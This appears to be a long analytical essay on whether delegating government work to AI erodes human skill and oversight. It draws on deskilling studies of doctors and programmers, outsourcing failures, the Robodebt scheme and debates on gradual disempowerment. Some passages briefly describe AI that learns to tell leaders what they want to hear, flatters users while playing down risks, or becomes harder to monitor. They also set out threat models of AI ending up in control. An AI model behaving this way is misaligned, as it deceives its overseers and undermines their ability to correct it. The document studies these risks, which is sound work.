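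The OECD also warns that relying too much on suppliers erodes a government's own knowledge. It accepts that buying AI can be faster and cheaper for well-defined tasks, but wants strong internal expertise where a system has serious consequences or uses sensitive data. Its figures do not test this warning, because they cover whether governments have strategies and assessments, not how skilled their staff are. Australia, one of the six countries with a dedicated strategy, still struggles to recruit computing staff. The 2025 figures also exclude the United States and Germany.

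### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer first needs time to check each case. If checking one Robodebt notice took an hour, 20,000 notices a week would have required more than 500 full-time staff. An agency that automates to save money will probably not hire them, and a reviewer with a minute per case will approve almost everything.

Checking a random sample would need far fewer people than checking every debt. Most debts were based on averaged income, so a few experienced officers who looked up the actual pay records for 100 of them would soon have found the fault. But a small sample can easily miss rare errors, and people whose cases were wrongly decided but not sampled still need a way to appeal.

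Robodebt's reviewers still had the necessary skills, because compliance officers had spent years doing the checks by hand. Experiments with doctors and programmers offer some evidence on how quickly such skills fade when people rely on AI.

A skilled reviewer also needs information that the system did not produce. Before Robodebt, compliance officers could see a person's file and obtain pay records from employers. A reviewer who sees only the annual total and the calculated debt can check only the arithmetic, which was usually right. People who received a demand had even less information, because the notices did not explain the calculation, so they could hardly know what to dispute.

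Finally, reviewers need the authority to act on what they find. Tribunal members had the skill, the evidence and the power to cancel a debt, but they could not stop the department from calculating other people's debts the same way. When reviewers keep finding the same error, someone must be able to suspend the system until it is fixed. That person should not answer to the managers responsible for the system's savings. At the Department of Human Services, senior managers measured success by reviews completed and money saved, and left their staff's concerns out of their reports to the minister.

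## Doctors and programmers who rely on AI

The first step in the suspected chain from delegation to lost control is that people who hand work to AI become worse at doing or judging it. The best evidence on this step comes from studies of programmers and of doctors who search the bowel for growths. The studies of doctors mostly concern whether experts lose a skill, while those of programmers concern whether learners acquire one.

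### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can now scan the video and mark anything that looks like a growth.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. As part of a separate randomised trial, the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers could therefore compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies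 and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

Before they had AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). Chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but the true fall could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 percentage points. The rate fell at all four clinics and for most of the doctors.

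The number of advanced adenomas found, the most dangerous kind, did not change. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of AI's effects on human judgement, describes this as hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But doctors found only about six advanced adenomas per 100 examinations, so the study could easily have missed a modest change.

### What else changed in the Polish clinics

Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the study. The clinics examined patients from their waiting lists instead, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the extra work might have tired the doctors or left them less time. The rise in examinations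 probably exaggerates the increase in workload, because the figures leave out the screening examinations that the clinics had stopped doing.

A change in patients is a more serious possibility. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall in the rate after adjusting for age and sex, but they did not know why 37 percent of the patients had needed an examination.

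Another of the study's figures suggests that something besides skill changed. On days with AI in the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without AI a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues think earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. But one would also expect this figure if the later patients had fewer growths or the doctors examined them more hastily. The study had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

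The fall was also very uneven. Roughly two thirds of it came from the five female doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, which could easily be chance. Rates fell most at the clinics where they started highest, and a group that does unusually well in one period often does less well in the next by chance alone.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have changed their habits without losing any ability. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who expect prompts from AI spend less effort searching and more on other parts of the examination, such as deciding what to do about a growth. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this shift harmless unless the AI is absent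 or wrong. In a reply published with the letter, three of the study's authors called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to test whether the effect was real.

### After doctors stop using AI

The closest thing to a replication found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp (a growth of any type) 5 millimetres or larger. For the seven less experienced doctors, this rose from 31.9 percent before AI to 39.5 percent with it, then fell to 36.3 percent after its removal. The rates for the six experienced doctors were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent. Only the less experienced doctors'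 improvement while using AI was statistically significant.

The experienced doctors' result is hard to reconcile with a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate, but it doesn't rule out a fall of up to about five percentage points. These doctors may never have relied on the AI enough to lose any skill. They gained nothing from it while they had it, and some doctors in the trial found its sound alerts disturbing.

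The two studies could both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. In government, a temporary loss like this would weaken oversight, because a human in the loop works with the AI all the time. It would be much less of a problem for taking work back from AI, since the staff who did so would soon recover their skills.

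The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. By the final phase, they had about 17 more months of practice than in the first, so one might expect them to have improved, and AI could have prevented some of that learning. But in earlier research that Pedersen and colleagues cite, trainees stopped improving after their first 300 colonoscopies, so these doctors may have had little left to learn.

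*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years. According to Pedersen and colleagues' summary, the doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived, and those with high detection rates improved faster. Gains from ordinary experience could again have hidden a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that Polish doctors trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those trained without it, but the study included only six doctors.

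*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. The evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse is therefore weak, at least over a few months or years. Britain's Inland Revenue relied on EDS for ten years, far longer than any of these studies lasted.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

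Programmers often have to learn a new library, a collection of ready-made code for a particular purpose. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomised trial for Anthropic, tested how AI affects this learning. The 52 participants, who all wrote code in Python at least once a week, had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant for help, including the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

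The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the group without AI about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either gap is large and unlikely to be due to chance. The people without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is why they learned more.

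Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Relied on it to find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
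| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People who asked for explanations learned about as much as those without AI, or more. But the groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that those who asked for explanations may have been stronger or more motivated learners.

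The instructions may also have increased the loss. Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as quickly as possible and paid them a flat fee, so they had little reason to spend time understanding Trio. An agency that judges its staff by how many cases they close creates much the same incentive. Using a chat assistant may have reduced the loss, because people had to think about what to ask it. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use AI agents, which need fewer instructions.

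### Skills that people never acquire

Someone who does badly without AI may have forgotten a skill or never learned it. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and their colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by giving 55 computing students three programming problems, with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT users scored 89 percent for their code and the others scored 69 percent. But the ChatGPT users scored lower on questions about the work, both immediately afterwards (41 percent against 53) and two days later (39 against 52). Both groups forgot little and at about the same rate, so the ChatGPT users had learned less to begin with. Some questions were about details of the students' own solutions, so the scores partly measure memory of those solutions rather than programming ability.

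Practice may restore an expert's faded skill, but not a skill that a recruit never learned. An agency whose recruits let AI do the work could therefore lose its expertise through retirements alone. California's highway projects suggest that this loss would be expensive.

Most courses that use AI do not seem to do this much damage. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of 1,069 people learning to program. Those who had learned with AI did much better than those who had not when the final test allowed AI, but only about as well when it did not. Six of the ten studies did not assign people at random. The results also varied widely, so the near-zero average difference on tests without AI could hide courses where AI helped and others where it did harm.

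AI improved learning in one randomised experiment. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards. A week later, again without AI, they scored 3.9 points higher and wrote somewhat better essays.

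The two experiments gave people very different reasons to use AI. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and paid them partly according to how well they did. Most of the students who used AI had it explain ideas, and they spent more of their time reading and less writing. About 9 percent had it write for them. Students with AI got better marks on their first essays than students without it, but the advantage was gone a week later. Shen and Tamkin's programmers, by contrast, were in a hurry and had no reason to expect a reward for learning.

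Other studies suggest that harm is common when people let AI do their thinking. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. After using AI, people did worse without it and were more likely to give up. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* notes that the harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions, not hints. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for help more often when it cost them less. Their later skill depended more on how much of the reasoning they had done themselves than on how often they had asked for help.

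These experiments are mostly short, but records of competitive programmers cover a much longer period. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming practice website from 2018 to 2025. Most users whose practice patterns suggested AI use improved more slowly. The exception was users who qualified for supervised contests that ban AI, perhaps because the qualifying rounds had excluded people who relied on AI instead of practising. Yao inferred AI use from patterns in the records, so this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a trial would provide.

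The effect of AI on skill may also depend on seniority. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study by Autor and colleagues in which senior patent lawyers who had used an AI drafting assistant later wrote better without AI, while junior lawyers did not. The senior lawyers may have known enough to learn from the drafts. If the same is true in government, AI could improve an agency's experts while leaving its recruits unable to replace them.

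### Doing the work and catching mistakes

Officials who review an AI system's decisions have to notice when the system is wrong, even though they may never have to do the work alone. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the gap between the two groups was largest on debugging (finding and explaining faults in code) and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not originally planned this comparison, so it needs confirmation. If it is confirmed, people who learn with AI may follow its work fairly well and still miss its mistakes.

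A skilled reviewer can also miss mistakes because they trust the system too much and don't watch it closely. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* distinguishes this complacency from deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies when AI was on, and another in which doctors reading breast scans detected less when they expected computer support. Both effects could occur without any loss of skill, so more training might not help much.

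Less research has examined whether people become worse at checking once the AI is gone. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which people were tested on new items immediately after using AI, and their accuracy on these tests fell over several weeks. It also cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues, which found that people did not lose skill later but also learned nothing lasting from the AI.

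Aviation researchers studied the same problem long before today's AI. Haslbeck and Hoermann found in 2016 that heavy use of automation had weakened airline pilots' manual flying. But skills fade at different rates. In a 2014 simulator study by Casner and colleagues, airline pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and scan their instruments fairly well, but had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. An agency that tests its staff only on routine steps could therefore overlook a loss of the judgement they need as reviewers.

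### Remedies, tested and untested

The best-tested remedy is to give hints instead of answers. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in Turkish high schools, students who practised mathematics with unrestricted AI later did worse without it than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints written by teachers largely avoided this harm. But *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) notes that a two-year trial of an AI tutor designed to coach found only small gains, no greater than those from ordinary practice software. In a smaller study, people whose chatbot answered questions with further questions did worse on an immediate test than people whose chatbot simply answered. Most of them also lost interest, and busy officials might be even less patient than students.

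Another proposal is that people attempt a problem, or ask for an explanation, before they see the AI's answer. The programmers and undergraduates who used AI this way did relatively well, but they had chosen this approach themselves. A proper test would assign people at random to attempt the problem first and measure their unaided work months later. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* finds that, apart from the school experiment, no sufficiently large randomised trial has compared how well people later work unaided after using AI that leaves the thinking to them and after using AI that does it for them.

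Regular practice without AI is the most obvious remedy for experts. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend it for doctors, either in routine work or in simulations, but do not test it. But the doctors in the Polish study still did almost half of their examinations without AI, so if AI did make them worse, frequent unaided work was not enough to prevent it. Practice with feedback on what they had missed might work better. Rotating staff between jobs with and without AI is a similar idea, but it seems that no trial has tested whether it preserves skill.

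Agencies could at least measure the problem. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to track doctors' performance with and without AI separately. An office could do the same by having staff decide a few cases without AI each month and comparing their decisions with carefully checked answers. Some cases should contain planted mistakes, to test whether staff can still catch them. In LSE's *Banking AI Gains Without Hollowing Workforce Capabilities*, a group of master's students report that public bodies train staff to use AI, but few seem to monitor whether existing skills are fading. They recommend that whole teams assess their skills together, because people can stay confident while their ability declines. This recommendation is also untested, and a team whose members have all stopped practising may be as overconfident as any one of them.

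## Whether the lesson carries over from contractors to AI

Studies of doctors and programmers test what AI does to individual skill. Gradual disempowerment concerns whole institutions, and most of the evidence about institutions that gave up their own work comes from contractors. An argument from contractors to AI needs these premises:

1. Governments that contracted out core work lost expertise, oversight, bargaining power or the ability to take the work back.
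2. They lost these abilities because their own staff stopped doing the work.
3. People who delegate work to AI stop doing it in the same way.
4. AI does not make up for the abilities they lose.
5. So many institutions delegate at once that none has experts to spare for the others.

If the first four premises hold, delegation to AI would erode people's ability to monitor and reverse decisions. The conclusion that they could never recover this ability also requires the fifth. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that every step between delegation and permanent disempowerment needs its own support, and the same is true of each premise here.

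### What went wrong with contractors

Some governments lost the ability to judge or control the work they outsourced. HMRC no longer knew what its computing should cost, and the Ministry of Justice could not make its probation companies do better work. But many American towns took services back without much trouble, so the losses seem to depend on how hard the work is to judge and how many suppliers want it.

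The cause of the losses is less certain, because several things besides idle staff weakened the governments' position. Only some of these causes apply to AI delegation.

| Cause of trouble | Where it appeared | Does AI delegation share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff did not do the work themselves | HMRC's tax systems | Yes, where AI takes over whole tasks |
| The agency was already short of staff | Coast Guard, highway departments | Yes, since staff shortages also push agencies towards AI |
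| The contract gave away control | Deepwater, probation | Only if the supplier owns the system or restricts its use |
| The supplier profited from poor work or a conflict of interest | Background checks, PwC | The company selling the AI may, but the AI itself earns nothing |
| Few companies competed | HMRC's Aspire contract | Less for AI models, more for platforms such as Maven |

Weak competition and contractors' pursuit of profit caused much of the harm from outsourcing, but governments can use AI without either. A government could run a freely available model on its own computers, with staff who gain nothing from overselling it. Anyone who predicts AI's effects from the total harm of contracting will therefore overestimate them.

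The risk would remain even without a profit motive, though. Robodebt was the government's own system, and savings targets distorted its managers' judgement much as a profit motive might have.

### AI as a delegate

The principal-agent analysis that economists apply to contractors also fits AI reasonably well. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, apply its standard assumptions to AI. An AI system's decisions affect people, officials cannot easily see how it makes those decisions, and its output may differ from what the government wants. That difference might come from biased training data or a badly defined goal, rather than from a contractor's motive to cut corners for money. The analysis also assumes that the government can dictate terms, which Wuttke and colleagues doubt when an outside company supplies the AI.

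Delegating government decisions to AI can raise three problems. Assessability, which is close to oversight, is whether officials can understand and evaluate the system's decisions. Dependency is whether the government could still take the work back after losing its own experts. Contestability is whether anyone can effectively challenge a decision. It deserves separate attention because, under Australia's Robodebt scheme, a successful tribunal appeal helped only the person who made it.

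If AI works well at first, governments use it more, and the good results hide their loss of control until that loss is large. Wuttke and colleagues call this danger "failure by success". In many of the contractor cases, poor work or high costs eventually gave the government a reason to leave. A government whose AI keeps producing good results might never look for a way out.

Wuttke and colleagues ran a survey experiment in the United Kingdom to test how the public would react, using answers from 1,198 people. Each person read three short, randomly assigned texts about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Some texts described officials doing the work, some described AI doing it with clear benefits, and others described AI with the same benefits but added one of the three problems.

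Reading only about AI's benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised people's sense of losing control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. Reading about any of the three problems raised that sense much more. It averaged 4.14 when officials did the work and 5.43 when the text warned that the government would become dependent on AI, and the other two problems had almost the same effect. All three reduced trust to below its level when officials did the work, and between 66 and 71 percent of those readers wanted the government to use less AI.

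The experiment by Wuttke and colleagues measured how people reacted to a text about dependency, which claimed that AI would erode the government's own abilities. It did not test whether this was true. No text described a contractor running the tax system while officials forgot how it worked. People might have found that just as worrying, so the results cannot show whether they object to AI in particular or to any government that cannot explain or undo its decisions.

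### The Chancellor Trap

People who use AI often keep part of the work. For example, an AI system may collect the evidence and draft a decision, which an official then reads and signs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, argues that deferring to AI is not in itself disempowering, but becomes so if it distorts people's picture of reality or leads them to judge or act against their own values.

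*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) explains how someone can keep the right to decide and still lose control. Whoever selects the evidence, drafts the options and defines success has much of the practical power. If leaders cannot check this preparatory work, they end up approving decisions that others have effectively made. Niu calls this problem a verification gap and illustrates it with three episodes from Chinese history.

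In the Qin court, the chancellor Zhao Gao showed the emperor a deer and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer, and the rest learned not to contradict him. Niu compares this to training AI on human ratings. If raters prefer agreeable answers, the AI can learn to tell leaders what they want to hear.

Tang dynasty emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military orders because the civil service was slow. The eunuchs gradually gained control over which reports reached the emperor first. This let them influence his decisions without forging anything, because a report that arrived after a decision could not affect it. Software that searches an agency's files and shows an official only the top results can influence decisions in a similar way.

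The Ming case most resembles a human in the loop. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister to keep all power for himself, but there were far too many documents for one person to answer. Secretaries began attaching a draft reply to each document. The emperor could reject any draft, but then someone had to work out a new reply, so approval became the normal response. An official with an AI system has another reason to approve its drafts, because a mistake is harder to excuse when it comes from overruling the system than when it comes from following it.

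The Ming emperors lacked the time to check the work they delegated, though they may have had the skill. The verification gap can therefore open as soon as work is delegated, long before anyone forgets how to do it. This fits Deepwater and Robodebt, where people who understood the faults had too little power to correct them. But Niu chose the three episodes because they illustrate the mechanism clearly, so they do not show how often rulers lost control to their secretaries. An emperor also had no free press or independent courts to tell him what his officials had left out.

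Niu also looked for signs of the trap in ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. If digital administration hides failures, fewer of them should reach the public as governments move services online. The 80 observations combine a United Nations index of online services with a database of publicly reported AI failures. When a country's index rose by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance that the database recorded any failure there the next year was about 10 percentage points lower.

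This is weak evidence. The result falls just short of statistical significance by the usual standard, and a second method gives a significant result but uses only six of the countries. The index had no clear relationship with the number of failures the database recorded per inhabitant. Niu also accepts that a well-run government may have fewer failures to report, and the data cannot distinguish a lack of failures from a lack of reporting. The database also covers private companies' failures, and a country can have excellent online forms without using much AI.

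Niu relies partly on known scandals. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a sign of possible fraud in childcare benefit claims, and officials then pursued the families it flagged. Niu's other main example, Robodebt, fits less well because it survived for years after its failures became public.

Niu proposes four remedies:

- AI systems should record which documents they found but left out.
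- Officials should have to inspect evidence or give reasons before they approve an important decision.
- The people who judge whether a system is safe should be independent of those responsible for its performance, and able to block its release.
- Every important recommendation should come with a written counter-argument.

All four take time, which Niu considers necessary for keeping control. An agency that adopts AI because it has too few people will struggle to find that time. AI could write the counter-arguments, but someone would still have to judge which side was right.

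### An illustration of losing and regaining skill

A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters how people learn. Suppose an agency's total skill starts at 100, and 12 percent of it disappears each year as people leave or forget. While people do all the work, they learn just enough to replace the loss. Then AI takes over 80 percent of the work.

If people learn only by doing the work, doing all of it adds 12 points of skill a year, and doing a fifth of it adds 2.4:

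next year's skill = 0.88 × this year's skill + 2.4

But people may also need experts to teach them. In that case the gain from a fifth of the work is 2.4 percent of the remaining skill, so it shrinks as experts disappear:

next year's skill = 0.88 × this year's skill + 0.024 × this year's skill

| | People learn from work alone | People also need experts |
|---|---|---|
| Skill after 5 years | 62 | 60 |
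| Time until skill falls below 50 | 7.7 years | 6.9 years |
| Skill after 10 years | 42 | 36 |
| Skill 10 years after people resume all the work | 84 | 36 |

The last row assumes that people take all the work back after ten years. If they can relearn from the work alone, they regain most of their skill within another decade. If they also need experts to teach them, resuming the work only stops the decline, because the remaining experts can train just enough people to replace those who leave. The agency then has to bring in outside experts to recover.

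An agency would struggle to tell which situation it was in, because the two declines look almost the same for years. The difference also affects how much work people should keep. Keeping half would hold skill at 50 or more indefinitely if people learn from work alone, but if they also need experts to learn from, it would only delay the fall below 50 until the eleventh or twelfth year.

The 12 percent is an assumption, and halving it would roughly double the time until skill fell below 50. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* uses a similar calculation to predict that institutions will pass a point of no return after about 18 years. It assumes that delegation destroys 8 percent of capacity a year and disuse another 9 percent, but its sources do not adequately support these rates. For example, it cites one study for losses of 10 to 20 percent a month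 in unused mental skills, but that study is titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. The 18-year prediction therefore has little more evidence behind it than the invented numbers above.

Real agencies probably fall between the two versions. Experienced Norwegian doctors showed no lasting loss after they stopped using AI and needed no outside teachers. The British probation service had far more new officers than its experienced staff could easily train, which is closer to the version where people need experts to teach them.

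### When everyone delegates at once

The governments that recovered their capacity could usually find experts elsewhere, as the Coast Guard did in the Navy. Contracting out moves expertise to another organisation without destroying it, because the contractor has to train people to do the work, whereas AI can do the work without anyone learning how.

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that delegating work to AI could gradually cut off the supply of experts. Earlier technologies such as cash machines and office software took over particular tasks but left beginners other ways into the occupation. AI often takes over the simple mental work that beginners train on. An organisation may then keep its senior staff but hire fewer juniors, and notice the shortage of experts only when the senior staff retire.

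Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, shows that skill could spread more slowly even if the number of junior jobs stays the same. In Ide's economic model, beginners learn tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that nobody can fully write down, by working beside an expert, and later become experts who teach other beginners. When machines take over more of the junior work, output rises at once, but the best experts need fewer beginners. Some beginners then work for weaker experts, learn less and have less to pass on.

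AI can also spread skill faster, if it saves the best experts enough time to supervise more beginners. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the harmful case better. That evidence shows that junior workers have fared relatively badly in occupations exposed to AI, but not yet whom they now work for or what they learn.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, extend the worry to a whole society. In their model, people's efforts to learn add to a shared stock of general knowledge, and accurate advice from AI gives them less reason to learn. If people cut back on learning readily enough and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually vanishes, even though everyone still gets good personal advice. Past a certain point, more accurate AI can leave people worse off.

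Recovery in this model is much like recovery in the illustration's case where people need experts. According to MIT's summary, recovery would require a temporary ban on AI agents until public knowledge had passed a tipping point, followed by a permanent limit on the AI's accuracy. But Acemoglu and colleagues find that better ways to share and combine human knowledge make a collapse less likely, and these would be much easier to introduce than a ban.

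*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) is sceptical, though it accepts some evidence of harm, such as a 25 percent decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. It points out that the predicted collapse depends on how readily people reduce their efforts, which nobody has measured, and that earlier technologies prompted similar alarms. It also objects to the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. That assumption already looks wrong, because AI systems now do original research. But the knowledge AI produces will help people oversee AI only if enough of them learn it.

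If many agencies use the same few AI models, they may also all make the same mistake at once, and an agency that asks another for a second opinion may get the same answer. Contractors rarely caused this problem. The Coast Guard's trouble with its integrator, for example, did not make the Navy's ships worse.

The speed of AI delegation raises the risk in some ways and lowers it in others. The Pentagon came to depend on Claude within months, and an AI system can make thousands of decisions before an auditor has read one. But after a quick change, experienced people are still in place for a while. In either version of the illustration, an agency that took all its work back after two years would have lost only about 18 percent of its skill. An agency is most at risk if it delegates quickly and then waits many years before trying to work without AI.

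Delegation to AI has not yet been broad enough to show whether outside experts would disappear. The nearest example is the British probation service, which has few outside experts to hire but is still slowly adding qualified officers.

### AI as teacher, checker and replacement

AI may also help people regain some of the knowledge they lose. A contractor has little reason to teach a customer how to do without it, whereas an AI tutor can explain the work to anyone who asks. If AI could pass on most of what experts know, an agency that had lost its experts could recover by resuming the work, as in the milder version of the illustration. The main obstacle is the tacit knowledge Ide describes, which experts cannot fully put into words for an AI system to learn. AI might still learn some of it from records of many past decisions.

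The experiments on learning suggest that people benefit when AI explains the work, but not when it does the work for them. To get that benefit, an agency would have to give staff time to learn, but it probably bought the AI to save time.

AI could also make governments less dependent on the contractors that maintain their old software. HMRC said it could not leave Capgemini because the company had 18 years of experience with its systems. AI agents can now read, document and rewrite very large programs in days or months, which makes such experience less valuable. HMRC could then maintain the new version itself or let other companies compete to do so.

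Rewriting the code is only part of leaving a supplier, though. HMRC would still have to test a rewritten system against every kind of tax return, because a failed handover could interrupt tax collection. It would also need people who knew what the system should do and where the old program was wrong. Cheaper programming doesn't help an agency that lacks the legal right to the software or the data, as might happen if the Pentagon wanted to leave Palantir's Maven. And if AI writes the new program and no one studies it, the agency will depend on AI instead of a contractor.

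An AI model can be easier to replace than a contractor, as the Pentagon found with Claude. A buyer can also run two models on the same cases before choosing one, which would be far too expensive with two probation companies. But a buyer that can switch models still depends on AI.

The strongest reason for optimism may be that AI can check work that people no longer have time to check, such as Robodebt's demands. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) adds that legislatures already rely on agencies that know far more than they do, and that administrative law has ways to manage this. It suggests that AI may be easier to supervise than an agency, because researchers can learn more about why an AI system acts as it does than about why a person does. An auditor can also test an AI system more thoroughly than officials would tolerate, by giving it the same case a thousand times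 and changing one fact each time.

Current trends make this harder to rely on. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

Using one AI system to check another also has limits. If both learned from similar data, they may make the same mistakes. Someone has to decide which is right when they disagree, and should occasionally test cases where they agree, in case both are wrong. A few experts could do this for many more decisions than they could review by hand. AI can therefore reduce the number of experts an agency needs, perhaps greatly, but an agency with none would have to accept the checker's results without verifying them, as the US personnel office once did with its contractor's.

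### Would people let it happen?

Even if delegation weakened many institutions, people might notice and reverse it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for treating technology as if it developed by its own logic and society did not respond. These accounts include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it. Jedlička expects AI to provoke political movements, conflict and different choices in different countries, perhaps long before the most advanced systems arrive, because people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened.

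The history of contracting supports this criticism. American towns often took services back, and Australian voters twice elected a party that promised to spend less on consultants. Wuttke and colleagues' experiment suggests that people would want less AI once they understood the risks. But Jedlička does not estimate how strong this resistance would be, and includes lock-in among the social forces that could shape the outcome. Australia also returned to using temporary staff, which shows that a popular promise may not be enough.

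*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a gradual loss of control to AI would give people years to study the problem, with increasingly capable AI to help them, whereas a sudden takeover might leave no time to respond. It also argues that if everyone were losing power, everyone would have a strong reason to stop it, and that leaders with truthful AI advisers would learn what was about to happen to them.

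However, governments have not been good at spotting gradual losses. Even auditors took years to recognise how heavily HMRC depended on its suppliers. A slow decline gives warning only if someone measures it, and competition can make people unwilling to act on the warning. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone, so those who refuse to delegate may fall behind while humans are still nominally in charge.

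*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. If the AI were reliably aligned with what people want and made wiser decisions than they do, refusing to hand over decisions could be a serious mistake. The essay guesses that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people. It finds gradual disempowerment more plausible if AI is slightly misaligned. Many companies might then compete to sell AI that flatters its users and plays down long-term risks, and most customers might prefer it.

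The blogger thezvi takes the opposite view in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, and considers disempowerment the default outcome even if every AI system does what its user wants. People would keep giving AI more power because each step helped them, and the steps together would leave AI in control of the future. The two writers disagree mainly about whether people with good AI advice could coordinate to stop a process that benefits each of them individually.

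Outsourcing to contractors provides only limited evidence on that dispute. A government that outsources too much harms mostly itself and its citizens, and it can stop without its rivals' agreement, whereas a country that gave up military AI would have to worry about countries that kept it. But within one country, the government can set rules that bind every agency, as Congress did when it barred the Coast Guard from hiring another private integrator.

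Some people would accept the loss of control. Matthew Barnett, commenting on a forum post about Kulveit and colleagues' paper, compared it to the decline of the aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution, which few people now regret. *Also very rough response*, a comment on another discussion of the paper, adds that kings and aristocrats sometimes gave up power because commoners' writing had sincerely convinced them to. But the aristocrats' power went to other people, who could understand the new arrangements and change them again. Whether a transfer to AI would be as welcome depends on what the AI would do with the power, and people without oversight could not determine that.

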